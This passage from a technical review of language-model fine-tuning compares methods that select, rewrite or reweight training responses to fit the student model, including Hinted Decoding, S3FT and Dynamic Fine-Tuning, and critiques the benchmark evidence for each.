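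Selecting by their local score, which judges each step from just the few before it, raised accuracy to 44.0% and 72.6%. They argue that students learn reusable steps and recombine them. Steps in new solutions usually had a close match in the training data (an average similarity of 0.935), while whole solutions did not (0.760). This is only mild support, because short passages tend to resemble each other more than long ones in any collection of text. More convincing evidence comes from varying how many preceding steps the score uses. With up to a quarter of them, it ranked the teachers correctly, but as the window grew, the ranking reverted to the wrong one.

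Yang and colleagues ran a larger test with 33 traces per problem, three from each teacher. The table shows the students' average accuracy on four maths benchmarks:

| How the traces were chosen | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Most probable | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Longest | 71.4 | 27.3 | 45.4 | 51.3 | 27.1 |
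| Rated best by a language model | 73.4 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Lowest ratio of rank to loss | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |
| All from QwQ-32B | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |

Choosing the most probable trace beat random choice by an average of only 1.1 points. Choosing by a language model's ratings, which did not take the student into account, gained 4.6 points, and choosing by Yang and colleagues' measure, the ratio of rank to loss, gained 7.3. Using QwQ-32B's traces for all five students would have gained 6.2, so most of the benefit was available without fitting the data to each student, although nobody could have known in advance that QwQ-32B was such a good choice.

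A test of teacher selection supports this reading. Yang and colleagues scored 200 traces from each of six teachers and used the scores to pick one teacher for each of five students. Selecting by average probability gave Magistral-Small for every student. Selecting by their own measure gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a better teacher, for every student. Both measures use the student's probabilities, but in this test neither led to different choices for different students.

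Selecting responses by likelihood seems to work when the candidates are of similar quality, as they are when one model wrote them all. When the candidates come from several thinking models, likelihood also reflects differences in verbosity and layout that have little to do with how much a student model can learn from a response.

### Is the most probable response just shorter or more generic?

The gains from GRAPE might come from some simpler property of the chosen responses, but shortness is probably not the explanation, because GRAPE-trained models probably wrote longer answers than models trained on random responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a model that writes short answers tends to have a lower raw win rate than its length-corrected one. In the Tülu and OLMo experiment, all three models showed this pattern after training on random responses, and the pattern reversed after GRAPE. Llama's raw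 and corrected win rates were 10.8% and 12.8% after random selection, and 15.2% and 14.8% after GRAPE. Longer answers would be expected if GRAPE chose longer responses, which is likely because it averages over tokens and text tends to become more predictable as it goes on.

Length could still explain part of the benefit. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on only the 1,000 examples with the longest responses could beat more elaborate selection methods. GRAPE raised the length-corrected win rates by 2.0 to 3.9 points, so the judge's bias toward long answers doesn't explain the whole gain. But the correction adjusts for the length of the trained model's answers, not the length of the training responses. A fairer control would compare GRAPE with random responses of the same length, which the preprint doesn't do.

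The concern that GRAPE picks generic text is harder to dismiss, because the most probable response is not a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with an average log-probability of −0.51 nats per toss. A typical sequence contains about 40 tails and averages about −0.67. Similarly, a bland or repetitive answer can score higher than anything the model would normally write. GRAPE can only choose from its pool, which limits the problem when every candidate is a reasonable answer, but a larger pool is more likely to contain an unusually predictable one.

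Ren and colleagues designed self-aligned perplexity partly to avoid rewarding such text, and used it to choose among combinations of teacher and prompt for generating answers. Across three student models and a range of tasks, the selected combinations gave an average accuracy of 64.19%, compared with 62.97% for the average combination. Always using Claude's direct answers came within 0.66 points of the selected combinations. The advantage over the average grew to 3.5 points on tasks where more training data made a large difference. On tasks such as GSM8K, where more data made little difference, no selection rule could gain much.

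The most direct test for generic text would be to train one model on the responses that are most probable under another. If those responses worked just as well, the benefit would not depend on fit to a particular model. Zhang, Dai and Peng's preprint does not report this test, but Tiwari and colleagues made a closely related comparison. They saved the responses a teacher wrote during its own reinforcement learning, then compared the teacher's probabilities for them with those of students from several model families. A student's most probable response also tended to rank near the top for the teacher. Agreement was highest for students in the teacher's own Qwen3 family and lowest for Gemma 2 2B.

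Tiwari and colleagues therefore select responses by the teacher's saved probabilities, without scoring them with the student. Their full recipe roughly matched ordinary distillation from the finished teacher on average, without generating any new data. But the recipe also sorts prompts by difficulty and adds DPO, so the result doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed. Still, the agreement between models suggests that much of what GRAPE measures is how predictable a response is to language models in general, with a smaller part specific to one model.

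*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* found that short reasoning can suit small students better, which gives some support to simplicity as an explanation. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found the opposite for somewhat larger students. Its Llama and Qwen students did better with a selection weighted towards long reasoning traces than with a random one, and better still with questions on which models disagreed. Both results concern which prompts or traces enter the dataset. GRAPE keeps the prompts fixed, so it can't gain by choosing easier questions, although it might choose an easier solution to the same question.

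### Other ways to use the student's judgement

Several newer methods still use the student to select traces, but replace plain likelihood with other criteria. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) gives a candidate trace to a frozen copy of the student and checks whether the student can then reach the verified answer. Among the traces that pass, it keeps the one that makes the student most confident in that answer. Predictable filler would not improve a trace's chance of selection under this rule unless it helped the student with the problem. *LARK* (2026) looks for traces that provide a favourable training signal for the current student.

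*Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) applies selection while the trace is being written. The teacher proposes several continuations at a time, the student picks one, and the teacher continues from there. The student first trains on a few of the teacher's traces to learn their format, because otherwise its choices would partly reflect unfamiliar markup. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) instead uses the student's distribution to choose among complete, correct traces, citing exposure bias as the reason.

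*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view to GRAPE and favours examples on which teacher and student differ most, reasoning that the student learns the teacher's skill from sentences it would not have written itself. Other work finds that students learn poorly from very improbable traces. Both can be true if the student can still follow the sentences it would not have written, and Yang and colleagues' measure is an attempt to find such examples.

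All of these methods choose among existing traces, so they can't find one that suits the student if no teacher has written it. Yang and colleagues suggest using their measure to guide the rewriting of traces instead.

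## Can outside responses be rewritten in the model's own words?

A developer can put a demonstration in the prompt, ask the model to restate it, and then train the model on the restated version with the demonstration removed from the prompt. This is meant to keep the outside writer's content but replace wording that the model would not have used. Unlike selecting from a pool of responses, this method needs only one correct answer per prompt.

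### SDFT-2024

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic recipe, called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning. This report calls it SDFT-2024 to distinguish it from an on-policy method that took the same name in 2026. The method gives an instruction-trained model an instruction and a reference answer, and prompts it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. For maths, a program compares the final answers and keeps the original response if they differ. The model then goes through ordinary SFT on the new dataset.

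The published examples mostly change the presentation. Three short lines of arithmetic became one paragraph that opens with "Here is the response", and a bare function call stayed the same but gained an explanation. The main results come from Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, so they are now mostly of historical interest. OpenFunctions tests calls to software functions, HumanEval tests programming, and MagiCoder is a set of programming exercises:

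| Trained on | Method | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| OpenFunctions | SFT | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| OpenFunctions | SDFT-2024 | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | SFT | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K | SDFT-2024 | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| MagiCoder | SFT | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| MagiCoder | SDFT-2024 | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

After training on OpenFunctions, the model lost some of its old skills unless the responses were rewritten. But the tests are small. The model solved 22 of HumanEval's 164 problems (13.4%) before training, 16 (9.8%) after training on the original responses, and 25 (15.2%) after training on rewritten ones. The OpenFunctions scores are all multiples of 1/112, so the rise from 34.8 to 36.6 is probably two questions. Even with rewriting, the function-calling score fell by more than half after training on MagiCoder.

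The effect was larger in chat. On AlpacaEval, an earlier version of the chat benchmark, the model won 66.0% of comparisons before training on GSM8K, 23.4% after ordinary SFT and 66.7% after SFT on rewritten answers. General knowledge barely changed under either method. This matches Joshi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning damages the form of a model's answers more than its knowledge. When Yang, Pang and colleagues mixed original and rewritten responses, forgetting decreased as the rewritten share rose. Rewriting also reduced the loss of safety training. The benefit was smaller on the newer Llama 3 8B, whose HumanEval score fell from 59.8 to 54.3 after ordinary SFT on OpenFunctions and to 56.1 after SFT on rewritten answers.

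Rewriting can also add mistakes where no program can check the answer. One rewritten explanation of Python included the false claim that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements of an array, when it returns only the second from last. *RAFT* (2026), a successor, adds a filter for changes in meaning and a step in which several models score the candidates.

### Using the model's own answer when it is right

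Many demonstrations need no rewriting, because the model can already answer the prompt. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on this, called S3FT. The starting model answers each prompt unaided, and if the answer is correct, it goes into the dataset. If the answer is wrong, the model rewrites the demonstration, and if the rewrite is also wrong, the original demonstration stays in the dataset.

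One of their examples asks for a Python function that adds two lists. The demonstration and the model's answer do the same thing, but the demonstration has a total log-probability of −84.3, compared with −36.6 for the model's answer. The demonstration names its inputs differently and stores the result in an extra variable, so part of the gap comes from its greater length.

They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on GSM8K, on MBPP (short programming tasks) and on questions about a passage, from a dataset called Natural Questions. Each cell gives accuracy on the trained task, then the average of four general benchmarks:

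| | GSM8K | MBPP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.3 / 64.6 | 22.2 / 64.6 | 64.7 / 64.6 |
| SFT | 53.4 / 60.2 | 32.8 / 61.9 | 60.0 / 58.8 |
| SDFT-2024 | 54.8 / 61.2 | 35.8 / 63.1 | 67.1 / 61.8 |
| S3FT | 56.9 / 62.1 | 39.4 / 63.6 | 67.1 / 62.1 |

S3FT differs from SDFT-2024 only in using the model's unaided answers where they are correct, so the last two rows suggest that an unaided answer is better training data than a prompted rewrite. The last column is the weakest evidence, because Mistral 7B Instruct itself judged correctness, and its judgments were right on 86% of a human-checked sample. Most of the drop in general performance came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. After SFT on GSM8K, the TruthfulQA score fell from 59.6 to 48.0, while MMLU fell only from 58.7 to 57.0.

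*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) follows the same order but gives the model more attempts. The model tries each maths problem ten times unaided, then ten more times with the teacher's solution in view and instructions to solve the problem in its own way. One correct attempt, chosen at random, goes into the dataset.

They also add importance weights to the loss, but they set the denominator, the token's probability under whatever produced the training text, to 1. This would be right only if the writer could have written nothing else. The weight is then just the token's current probability, so a token at 0.01 gets a fiftieth of the weight of one at 0.5. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), an earlier method, uses the same weights on unmodified demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

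| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| Rewriting | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| Weights | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| Rewriting and weights | 42.0 | 24.1 |

The weights alone helped more than rewriting alone on both models. With the weights, rewriting added 5.4 points for Qwen but only 1.5 for Llama. *Mind the Gap* attributes Llama's smaller benefit to its instruction training, but without the weights, rewriting helped Llama slightly more than Qwen. It seems more likely that the two changes overlap, since both reduce the influence of improbable tokens.

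All of these scores come from sampling at temperature 1, where a model draws unlikely tokens with the full probability it assigns them. Both changes probably concentrate the model's probability on fewer wordings, which would reduce mistakes at this temperature even if the model had learned no more mathematics. Testing at a lower temperature would show how much of the gain remains.

### Training a model to rewrite

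Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point out that prompted rewriting can produce responses that the model is still unlikely to give to the question alone. The model sees the demonstration and the rewriting instructions as it writes, so its response is likely given that longer prompt. SFT then trains the model to give the same response when it sees only the question.

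They solve this by training the rewriter with GRPO. The rewriter is the starting model plus a small set of trainable weights, and it writes ten versions of each demonstration. To test whether a version is consistent with the task, a program checks its final answer and, if that is right, DeepSeek-V3.2 judges whether the reasoning is sound. Versions that fail get a reward of 0, and those that pass get 1 plus weighted rewards for fit and diversity.

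The fit reward uses the average loss per token, L, that the frozen starting model assigns to the rewrite after seeing only the question. If the passing versions of a demonstration have mean loss μ and standard deviation σ, then

fit reward = 1 / (1 + exp[(L − μ) / σ])

A version with average loss scores 0.5, and one with loss a standard deviation below average scores 0.73. A separate embedding model measures how much the versions in a group differ in meaning, and the diversity reward goes to those that increase the average difference. This discourages the rewriter from converging on one template.

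Wang and colleagues trained the rewriter on 50,000 maths problems and used it to rewrite another 50,000 for SFT, keeping the demonstration wherever the rewrite failed. Each cell gives average accuracy in maths, then on general benchmarks without maths. In these runs, the version of *Mind the Gap* has no importance weights, and GRPO trains the model directly on maths:

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
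|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4 / 27.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | 10.6 / 40.5 |
| SFT | 15.4 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 15.4 / 32.8 |
| SDFT-2024 | 13.8 / 23.8 | 19.8 / 40.3 | 13.8 / 35.4 |
| *Mind the Gap* | 12.9 / 24.4 | 20.3 / 40.4 | 14.6 / 34.4 |
| GRPO | 12.9 / 25.9 | 19.8 / 43.2 | 13.6 / 36.3 |
| Trained rewriter | 15.1 / 25.9 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 16.5 / 37.6 |

The older rewriting methods reduced forgetting but lost much of SFT's improvement in maths, whereas the trained rewriter kept most or all of it. The SFT baseline may be weaker than it could be, because all the SFT runs used a batch size of 128 and one learning rate per model. Joshi and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting by retuning batch size and learning rate.

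An ablation by Wang and colleagues on Llama 3.2 3B gives better evidence that fit matters. Removing only the fit reward hardly changed the share of rewrites that passed the check (74.6% against 75.0%) and lowered maths accuracy by 0.4 points. But the general score dropped from 43.2 to 39.4, slightly below SDFT-2024's. Removing the diversity reward instead lowered maths accuracy to 20.2 and the general score to 40.9.

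The trained rewriter may reach its low loss partly by adding predictable text. For the problem of finding the largest three-digit base-8 number divisible by 7, the average loss was 0.74 for the demonstration, 0.63 for a prompted rewrite and 0.44 for the trained rewriter's version. That last version is the longest of the three, although Wang and colleagues describe it as keeping only the essentials. It has six headed steps, and the first restates the question. Just and colleagues had found that repetition lowers average loss, and the fit reward does not prevent repetition. Such text might still reduce forgetting, because it requires few changes to the model.

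The method takes a lot of compute if the rewriter is used only once. Training the rewriter on the 3B model took 38.2 GPU-hours, compared with 5.5 for SFT and 33.4 for direct GRPO. But a developer can reuse the rewriter for the same starting model. The rewriter trained on maths also rewrote answers to medical exam questions, and the model fine-tuned on those rewrites scored 63.9% on the exam and 43.2% on the general benchmarks, compared with 64.8% and 35.6% for ordinary SFT.

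### Hinted Decoding

Zhang and colleagues leave the rewriter's weights alone and change how it chooses each token. In Hinted Decoding, the model makes two predictions at every position. One, p_m, comes from the question alone. The other, p_I, comes from an "imitator", the same model with the reference answer, its own analysis of that answer, and an example of its usual style in the prompt. The next token comes from a mixture of the two:

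log p = (1 − λ) log p_I + λ log p_m + constant

λ = β × H(p_I), limited to the range from 0 to 1

H(p_I) is the entropy of the imitator's prediction, β is a setting the developer chooses, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Entropy is low when the imitator puts nearly all its probability on one token, usually because that token carries content from the reference answer, and the imitator's prediction then dominates. When several words would do, entropy is high and the model's own predictions have more influence.

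In this example, β = 1 and entropy is in nats. At one position, the imitator gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99, while the model alone gives it 0.2 and a wrong digit 0.8. The imitator's entropy is 0.056, and the mixture gives the correct digit 0.99. At another position, the imitator gives "so" and "hence" 0.5 each, while the model alone gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator's entropy there is 0.69, and the mixture gives "so" 0.82.

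Zhang and colleagues derive the mixture by maximising centred log-likelihood under the question-only model, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator. The entropy term in the centred score is the same for every candidate token, so only the log-probability term affects the choice. Their theory of fit therefore motivates the method but determines little of its form.

The mixture can also produce wrong reasoning followed by the right answer, because the imitator has access to it. Hinted Decoding therefore turns the imitator off at the marker that separates the reasoning from the answer, and the question-only model writes the answer from the reasoning alone. If the reasoning led to a wrong result, the final answer will usually be wrong too, and a filter can discard the response.

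In the main experiment, the model first tried each problem once and used rewriting only for those it got wrong. The original solutions came from DeepSeek R1. Each cell gives accuracy in competition maths, then in general reasoning:

| | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.1 / 48.3 | 33.5 / 61.8 | 43.6 / 59.4 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 23.9 / 52.1 | 30.1 / 59.9 | 39.4 / 58.3 |
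| Rejection sampling, up to 16 tries | 23.6 / 47.4 | 34.2 / 60.4 | 42.7 / 59.4 |
| Prompted rewriting | 25.0 / 53.0 | 35.1 / 60.3 | 43.7 / 59.8 |
| Hinted Decoding | 25.5 / 52.9 | 36.6 / 60.3 | 44.6 / 60.2 |

Training on R1's solutions helped the base model but harmed the two models that already had a settled style, and rewriting the solutions avoided that harm. Hinted Decoding beat prompted rewriting by 0.6 to 1.5 points in competition maths. Much of this advantage depends on the check for contradictions, since the instruct model scored 35.2 without it, about the same as with prompted rewriting. Fixing λ at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 gave scores between 33.2 and 34.0, not meaningfully better than the 33.9 from training on the correct first attempts alone.

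The size of the gain is uncertain because the appendix gives different results for the instruct model. There, Hinted Decoding scores 34.1 in competition maths, only half a point above the starting model, and SFT on R1's solutions scores 15.1 instead of 30.1.

Closer fit did little to reduce forgetting in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but it made a clear difference in Wang and colleagues' ablation. This is possibly because Zhang and colleagues' datasets already contained the model's own correct answers for problems it had solved, so the rewriting method affected only part of the text.

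### Prompts the model cannot solve

Fit and correctness conflict most on problems that the model can't solve, since the answers it would naturally write are wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, guided rewriting barely improved fit on these problems. The average total log-probability rose only from −281 for the demonstration to −259 for the guided rewrite. On problems that Qwen solved unaided, it rose from −184 for the demonstration to −83 for the model's own answer. These are totals, so longer rewrites could hide some improvement. Still, adding the guided rewrites alone to weighted training raised accuracy by 1.8 points, close to the 2.2 points from the model's unaided answers. Some of the benefit may come from something other than fit, such as more explicit steps.

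Zhang and colleagues also tried Hinted Decoding on the questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed eight times in a row. The scores are centred log-likelihoods:

| How the answer was written | Correct (%) | Average score per token | Tokens scoring below −1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, temperature 0.7 | 0 | +0.012 | 1.1 |
| Prompted rewriting | 100 | −0.113 | 7.3 |
| Hinted Decoding, β = 1 | 91.7 | −0.064 | 4.0 |
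| Hinted Decoding, β = 3 | 95.8 | −0.058 | 3.7 |
| Hinted Decoding, β = 5 | 70.8 | −0.016 | 2.4 |
| Hinted Decoding, β = 10 | 54.2 | +0.048 | 0.9 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, prompted rewrites can look like the model's own writing to a person while remaining statistically distinct from it. The scores support the statistical difference, but the resemblance is the researchers' own impression, which they did not test with readers. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 24 problems, in which case the results for β = 1 and β = 3 would differ by a single answer. It is clearer that giving the question-only model more influence improves fit but, beyond a certain point, makes many of the answers wrong.

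In principle, making a response correct should reduce its fit to the model much less than prompted rewriting does. A lemma in *RL's Razor* shows that the nearest distribution of correct answers is −log p away from the model, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. Even if the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, this distance is only 9.2 nats for the whole response. A 500-token rewrite that averages −0.113 per token has a total score of about −57. The two measures are not the same, but the difference suggests that most of the mismatch comes from how the rewrite reaches the answer and words the steps. Finding one of the model's own correct answers could take thousands of attempts, so rewriting is a substitute that takes less compute.

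One of Zhang and colleagues' examples suggests that a model can adopt an unfamiliar method with little loss of fit. In the competition problem, the dataset solution used Vieta's formulas and averaged −0.251. Hinted Decoding began in the model's usual way, by solving for each root, then switched to the sum and product of the roots and reached the right answer. That response averaged +0.026, so most of the original mismatch seems to have come from wording and layout.

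Another example shows why a correct answer and good fit are not enough. The problem asks for the largest whole number k that satisfies an inequality, and the dataset's solution tries t = 2/3 without explaining why. The hinted version tries the same value, also without explanation, and claims without proof that k = 13 always works. Its average score rose from −0.325 to +0.022, and its final answer is correct, so it passes both tests. A model trained on many such answers might learn to produce convenient values without learning how to find them.

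The methods also differ in how they handle failed rewrites. S3FT kept the original demonstration for 8% of GSM8K problems and 37% of MBPP tasks. *Mind the Gap* kept it for 16% of problems with Qwen and 10% with Llama, and the trained rewriter kept it for 25% with Llama 3.2 3B. These demonstrations belong to the hardest problems and tend to fit the model's distribution worst. In *Mind the Gap*, their average total log-probability under Qwen was −296. Hinted Decoding instead discards the examples it fails to rewrite, so the model learns nothing from problems that remain too hard for it.

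Wang and colleagues tried both keeping and dropping about 12,500 demonstrations that the rewriter had failed to restate. On the 3B model, dropping them lowered maths accuracy from 21.1 to 20.3 and raised the general score from 43.2 to 43.7. These differences are small, but they suggest that a minority of poorly fitting demonstrations can be worth keeping for their content. The importance weights in *Mind the Gap* offer a compromise by keeping the hard demonstrations but reducing the influence of the least probable tokens, which may include the ones that introduce a new method.

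## Can the loss be changed instead of the data?

Changing the loss usually takes much less compute than rewriting a dataset, because the demonstrations stay the same and only the weight of each demonstration or token changes. The best-known methods give less weight to tokens that are improbable under the model. Their usual justification is that SFT is a flawed form of reinforcement learning.

### SFT as a policy gradient

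Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own samples, whereas SFT averages over demonstrations. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient in the form that reinforcement learning uses. For a prompt x with demonstration y\*, they sum over all possible responses y, then multiply and divide by π(y | x):

∇ log π(y\* | x) = Σ 1[y = y\*] × ∇ log π(y | x)

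= Σ π(y | x) × ( 1[y = y\*] / π(y | x) ) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The term 1[y = y\*] is 1 if the response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The second line is an average over the model's own samples. SFT is therefore equivalent to on-policy reinforcement learning in which only an exact copy of the demonstration earns a reward, with a weight of one over the response's probability. *GFT* (2026) repeats this derivation.

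Wu and colleagues blame that weight for SFT's poor generalisation. They argue that an improbable demonstration's enormous weight makes updates too large and training unstable. The identity is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion. In the earlier four-token example, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.01, the model would write the demonstration in about 36 of every 10,000 samples, each time with a weight of 278. Since 0.0036 × 278 is 1, the weight exactly offsets the rarity. Such weights would make the gradient very noisy if developers estimated it by sampling, but SFT computes it directly from the demonstration.

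The weight also depends on how one describes SFT. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats it as reward-weighted training on a fixed dataset, where every demonstration has a reward of 1. The average is then over the dataset rather than the model's samples, so no factor of one over the probability appears.

### Do SFT gradients explode?

Zhang and colleagues state the worry more strongly. As a token's probability p approaches zero, they write, the gradient grows in proportion to 1/p and "explodes towards infinity". The derivative of −log p with respect to p is indeed −1/p. But training doesn't adjust p directly. It adjusts the network's weights, which produce a raw score (a logit) for every possible token, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities. A small increase in the target token's score raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient with respect to the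 score is

−1/p × p(1 − p) = p − 1

The 1/p cancels, and the size of the gradient for the target token's score never exceeds 1. The gradients for the other tokens' scores are those tokens' probabilities, which add up to 1 − p. The gradient for the network's weights also depends on how strongly the weights affect the scores, but the loss adds no factor of 1/p there either.

Surprising tokens do still dominate SFT updates. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, reverses this. It multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

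DFT loss = −Σ pₜ × log pₜ

Training treats the first pₜ as a constant. (If it didn't, the loss would fall to zero as pₜ fell to zero, and training would make any token with a probability below about 0.37 even less likely.) The gradient for the target token's score is then p(p − 1):

| Token's probability | Size of SFT gradient | Size of DFT gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
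| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

DFT gives a token with probability 0.01 the same push as one with probability 0.99, even though the model has almost nothing left to learn about the second. In the four-token example, the last token accounts for 55% of the total push on the target scores under SFT and 2% under DFT. DFT therefore largely ignores surprising tokens and concentrates on those the model already considers plausible, rather than taming an exploding gradient. Wu and colleagues contrast it with focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives hard examples more weight.

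Their derivation applies to whole responses, so the weight would be the probability of the entire text. For a hundred-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.3 nats per token, that is about one in ten trillion. They avoid these tiny numbers by weighting each token separately. The result is the gradient of the sum of the token probabilities. This sum is the expected number of correct guesses if the model sampled a guess for each token of the demonstration, given the tokens before it.

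This change sharpens the model's predictions. Suppose the demonstrations continue a phrase with "so" 60% of the time and "hence" 40% of the time. SFT learns those proportions, but the best policy under DFT is to write "so" every time, because that matches the demonstrations 60% of the time and any mixture matches them less often.

### What DFT achieved

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of maths problems. They sampled 16 answers to each test question at temperature 1. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in per cent:

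| Starting model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT beat SFT with every model, and on the 1.5B model it did so at all four learning rates tested. Its advantage was only 1.4 points for the smaller Llama model but over 13 for the two Qwen models, which had the highest scores before training, as one would expect of a loss that mainly strengthens what a model can already partly do. DFT also helped with programming. Training on 10,000 highly rated chat responses raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score from 62.2% to 67.7% with DFT but lowered it to 54.9% with SFT.

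Better demonstrations helped SFT more than they helped DFT. When Wu and colleagues trained the 1.5B Qwen model on DeepSeek R1's solutions instead, SFT reached 29.2% and DFT 38.2%. Some of DFT's advantage on NuminaMath may therefore come from ignoring flaws in that dataset.

Another of their experiments suggests a different source of the gain. They sampled four answers per question from the 1.5B model itself and kept the correct ones, about 140,000 in all. SFT on these answers scored 24.0%, GRPO 32.0% and DFT 35.4%. DFT's lead over SFT was nearly as large as on NuminaMath, even though these answers contained no outside writer's habits to filter out. Sharpening is a likely explanation, because these scores also come from sampling at temperature 1. As with *Mind the Gap*, a sharper model would make fewer slips at that temperature even if it had learned no new mathematics.

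Zhang and colleagues tested at temperature 0.3, and DFT did much worse. They trained on R1's solutions to a different set of maths problems and tuned the learning rate for each method. With Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without Qwen2.5-Math's specialised training, DFT lowered competition maths accuracy from 22.1% to 17.1%, while SFT raised it to 23.9%. On easier maths benchmarks, DFT lowered the score from 42.1% to 31.3%, while SFT raised it to 44.2%. On an instruction-trained model and a thinking model, DFT and SFT were almost equal in competition maths, but DFT lowered general reasoning scores more. For the instruction-trained model, the general reasoning score fell from 61.8 to 59.9 with SFT and to 56.1 with DFT.

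These runs differ from the original ones in too many ways to show that temperature was responsible, but they do show that the original result doesn't hold for every model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues tune each method separately because changing the token weights also changes the total size of the update. With Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, multiplying the whole loss by a constant makes almost no difference, but changing the relative weights of tokens can still shift the best learning rate.

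### Sampling one token at a time

*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds sampling to SFT without generating whole responses. At each position in a demonstration, the method samples several candidate tokens from the current model. It uses the demonstration's own token to determine their rewards, then applies a policy-gradient update that makes the rewarded token more likely. Ming and colleagues report that this consistently beat SFT in maths, programming and general reasoning, and take the result as evidence that on-policy data improves generalisation.

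The method is closer to DFT than that interpretation suggests. If a candidate earns 1 for matching the demonstration and 0 otherwise, the expected reward at a position is p, the probability of the demonstration's token, and its gradient with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p). This is the DFT update, except that sampling adds noise. With eight candidates, a token with probability 0.01 has an 8% chance of appearing, so on most passes it earns no reward. A penalty for wrong candidates changes the size of the expected update but not its direction.

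The text before each position still comes from the demonstration, so exposure bias remains. If DFT produces the same average update from a fixed dataset without sampling, a gain over SFT is evidence that weighting tokens this way helps, rather than evidence that fresh data helps.

### In-Distribution Finetuning

DFT gives every token with a probability of 0.01 the same weight, whether the model was confident of another token or had a hundred reasonable options. In-Distribution Finetuning (IDFT), which Zhang and colleagues developed, distinguishes between these cases with the centred log-likelihood φ, a token's log-probability plus the entropy H of the model's prediction:

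IDFT loss = −(1/L) Σ p^γ × log p

γ = exp(−φ) = 1 / (p × e^H)

L is the number of tokens in the response. The quantity e^H is roughly the number of options the model is choosing among, so γ is 1 when the token's probability is what one would expect with that many equally likely options. The table assumes that training treats p^γ as a constant weight, as DFT does with p:

| Token and context | p | φ | γ | DFT weight | IDFT weight |
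|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite in a confident prediction | 0.91 | +0.41 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| One of nine alternatives to that favourite | 0.01 | −4.1 | 61 | 0.01 | under 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| One of a hundred equal options | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

IDFT removes a surprising token from training in a confident context, but in an uncertain one it gives the token a weight similar to DFT's or larger. At an entropy of 6 nats, for example, a token with probability 0.01 would get a weight of 0.32. Zhang and colleagues chose the exponential partly to cancel the supposed explosion at low probabilities. That part of the motivation fails, but distinguishing between the two contexts still makes sense.

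They report that IDFT generally beat SFT and DFT on two Qwen2.5-Math models, again with the learning rate tuned for each method. They also combined IDFT with Hinted Decoding, their rewriting method. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the SFT loss with IDFT raised the competition maths score from 25.5% to 27.4%. It slightly lowered the score on the instruction-trained model (from 36.6% to 36.2%) and the thinking model (from 44.6% to 43.8%). Rewriting had already made the text fit those two models better, so IDFT may have had little left to improve.

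### Importance-weighted SFT

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different connection between the two kinds of training. Suppose a known reference policy wrote the dataset and somebody removed the failures. Importance weighting gives the model's expected reward as an average over the reference policy's responses:

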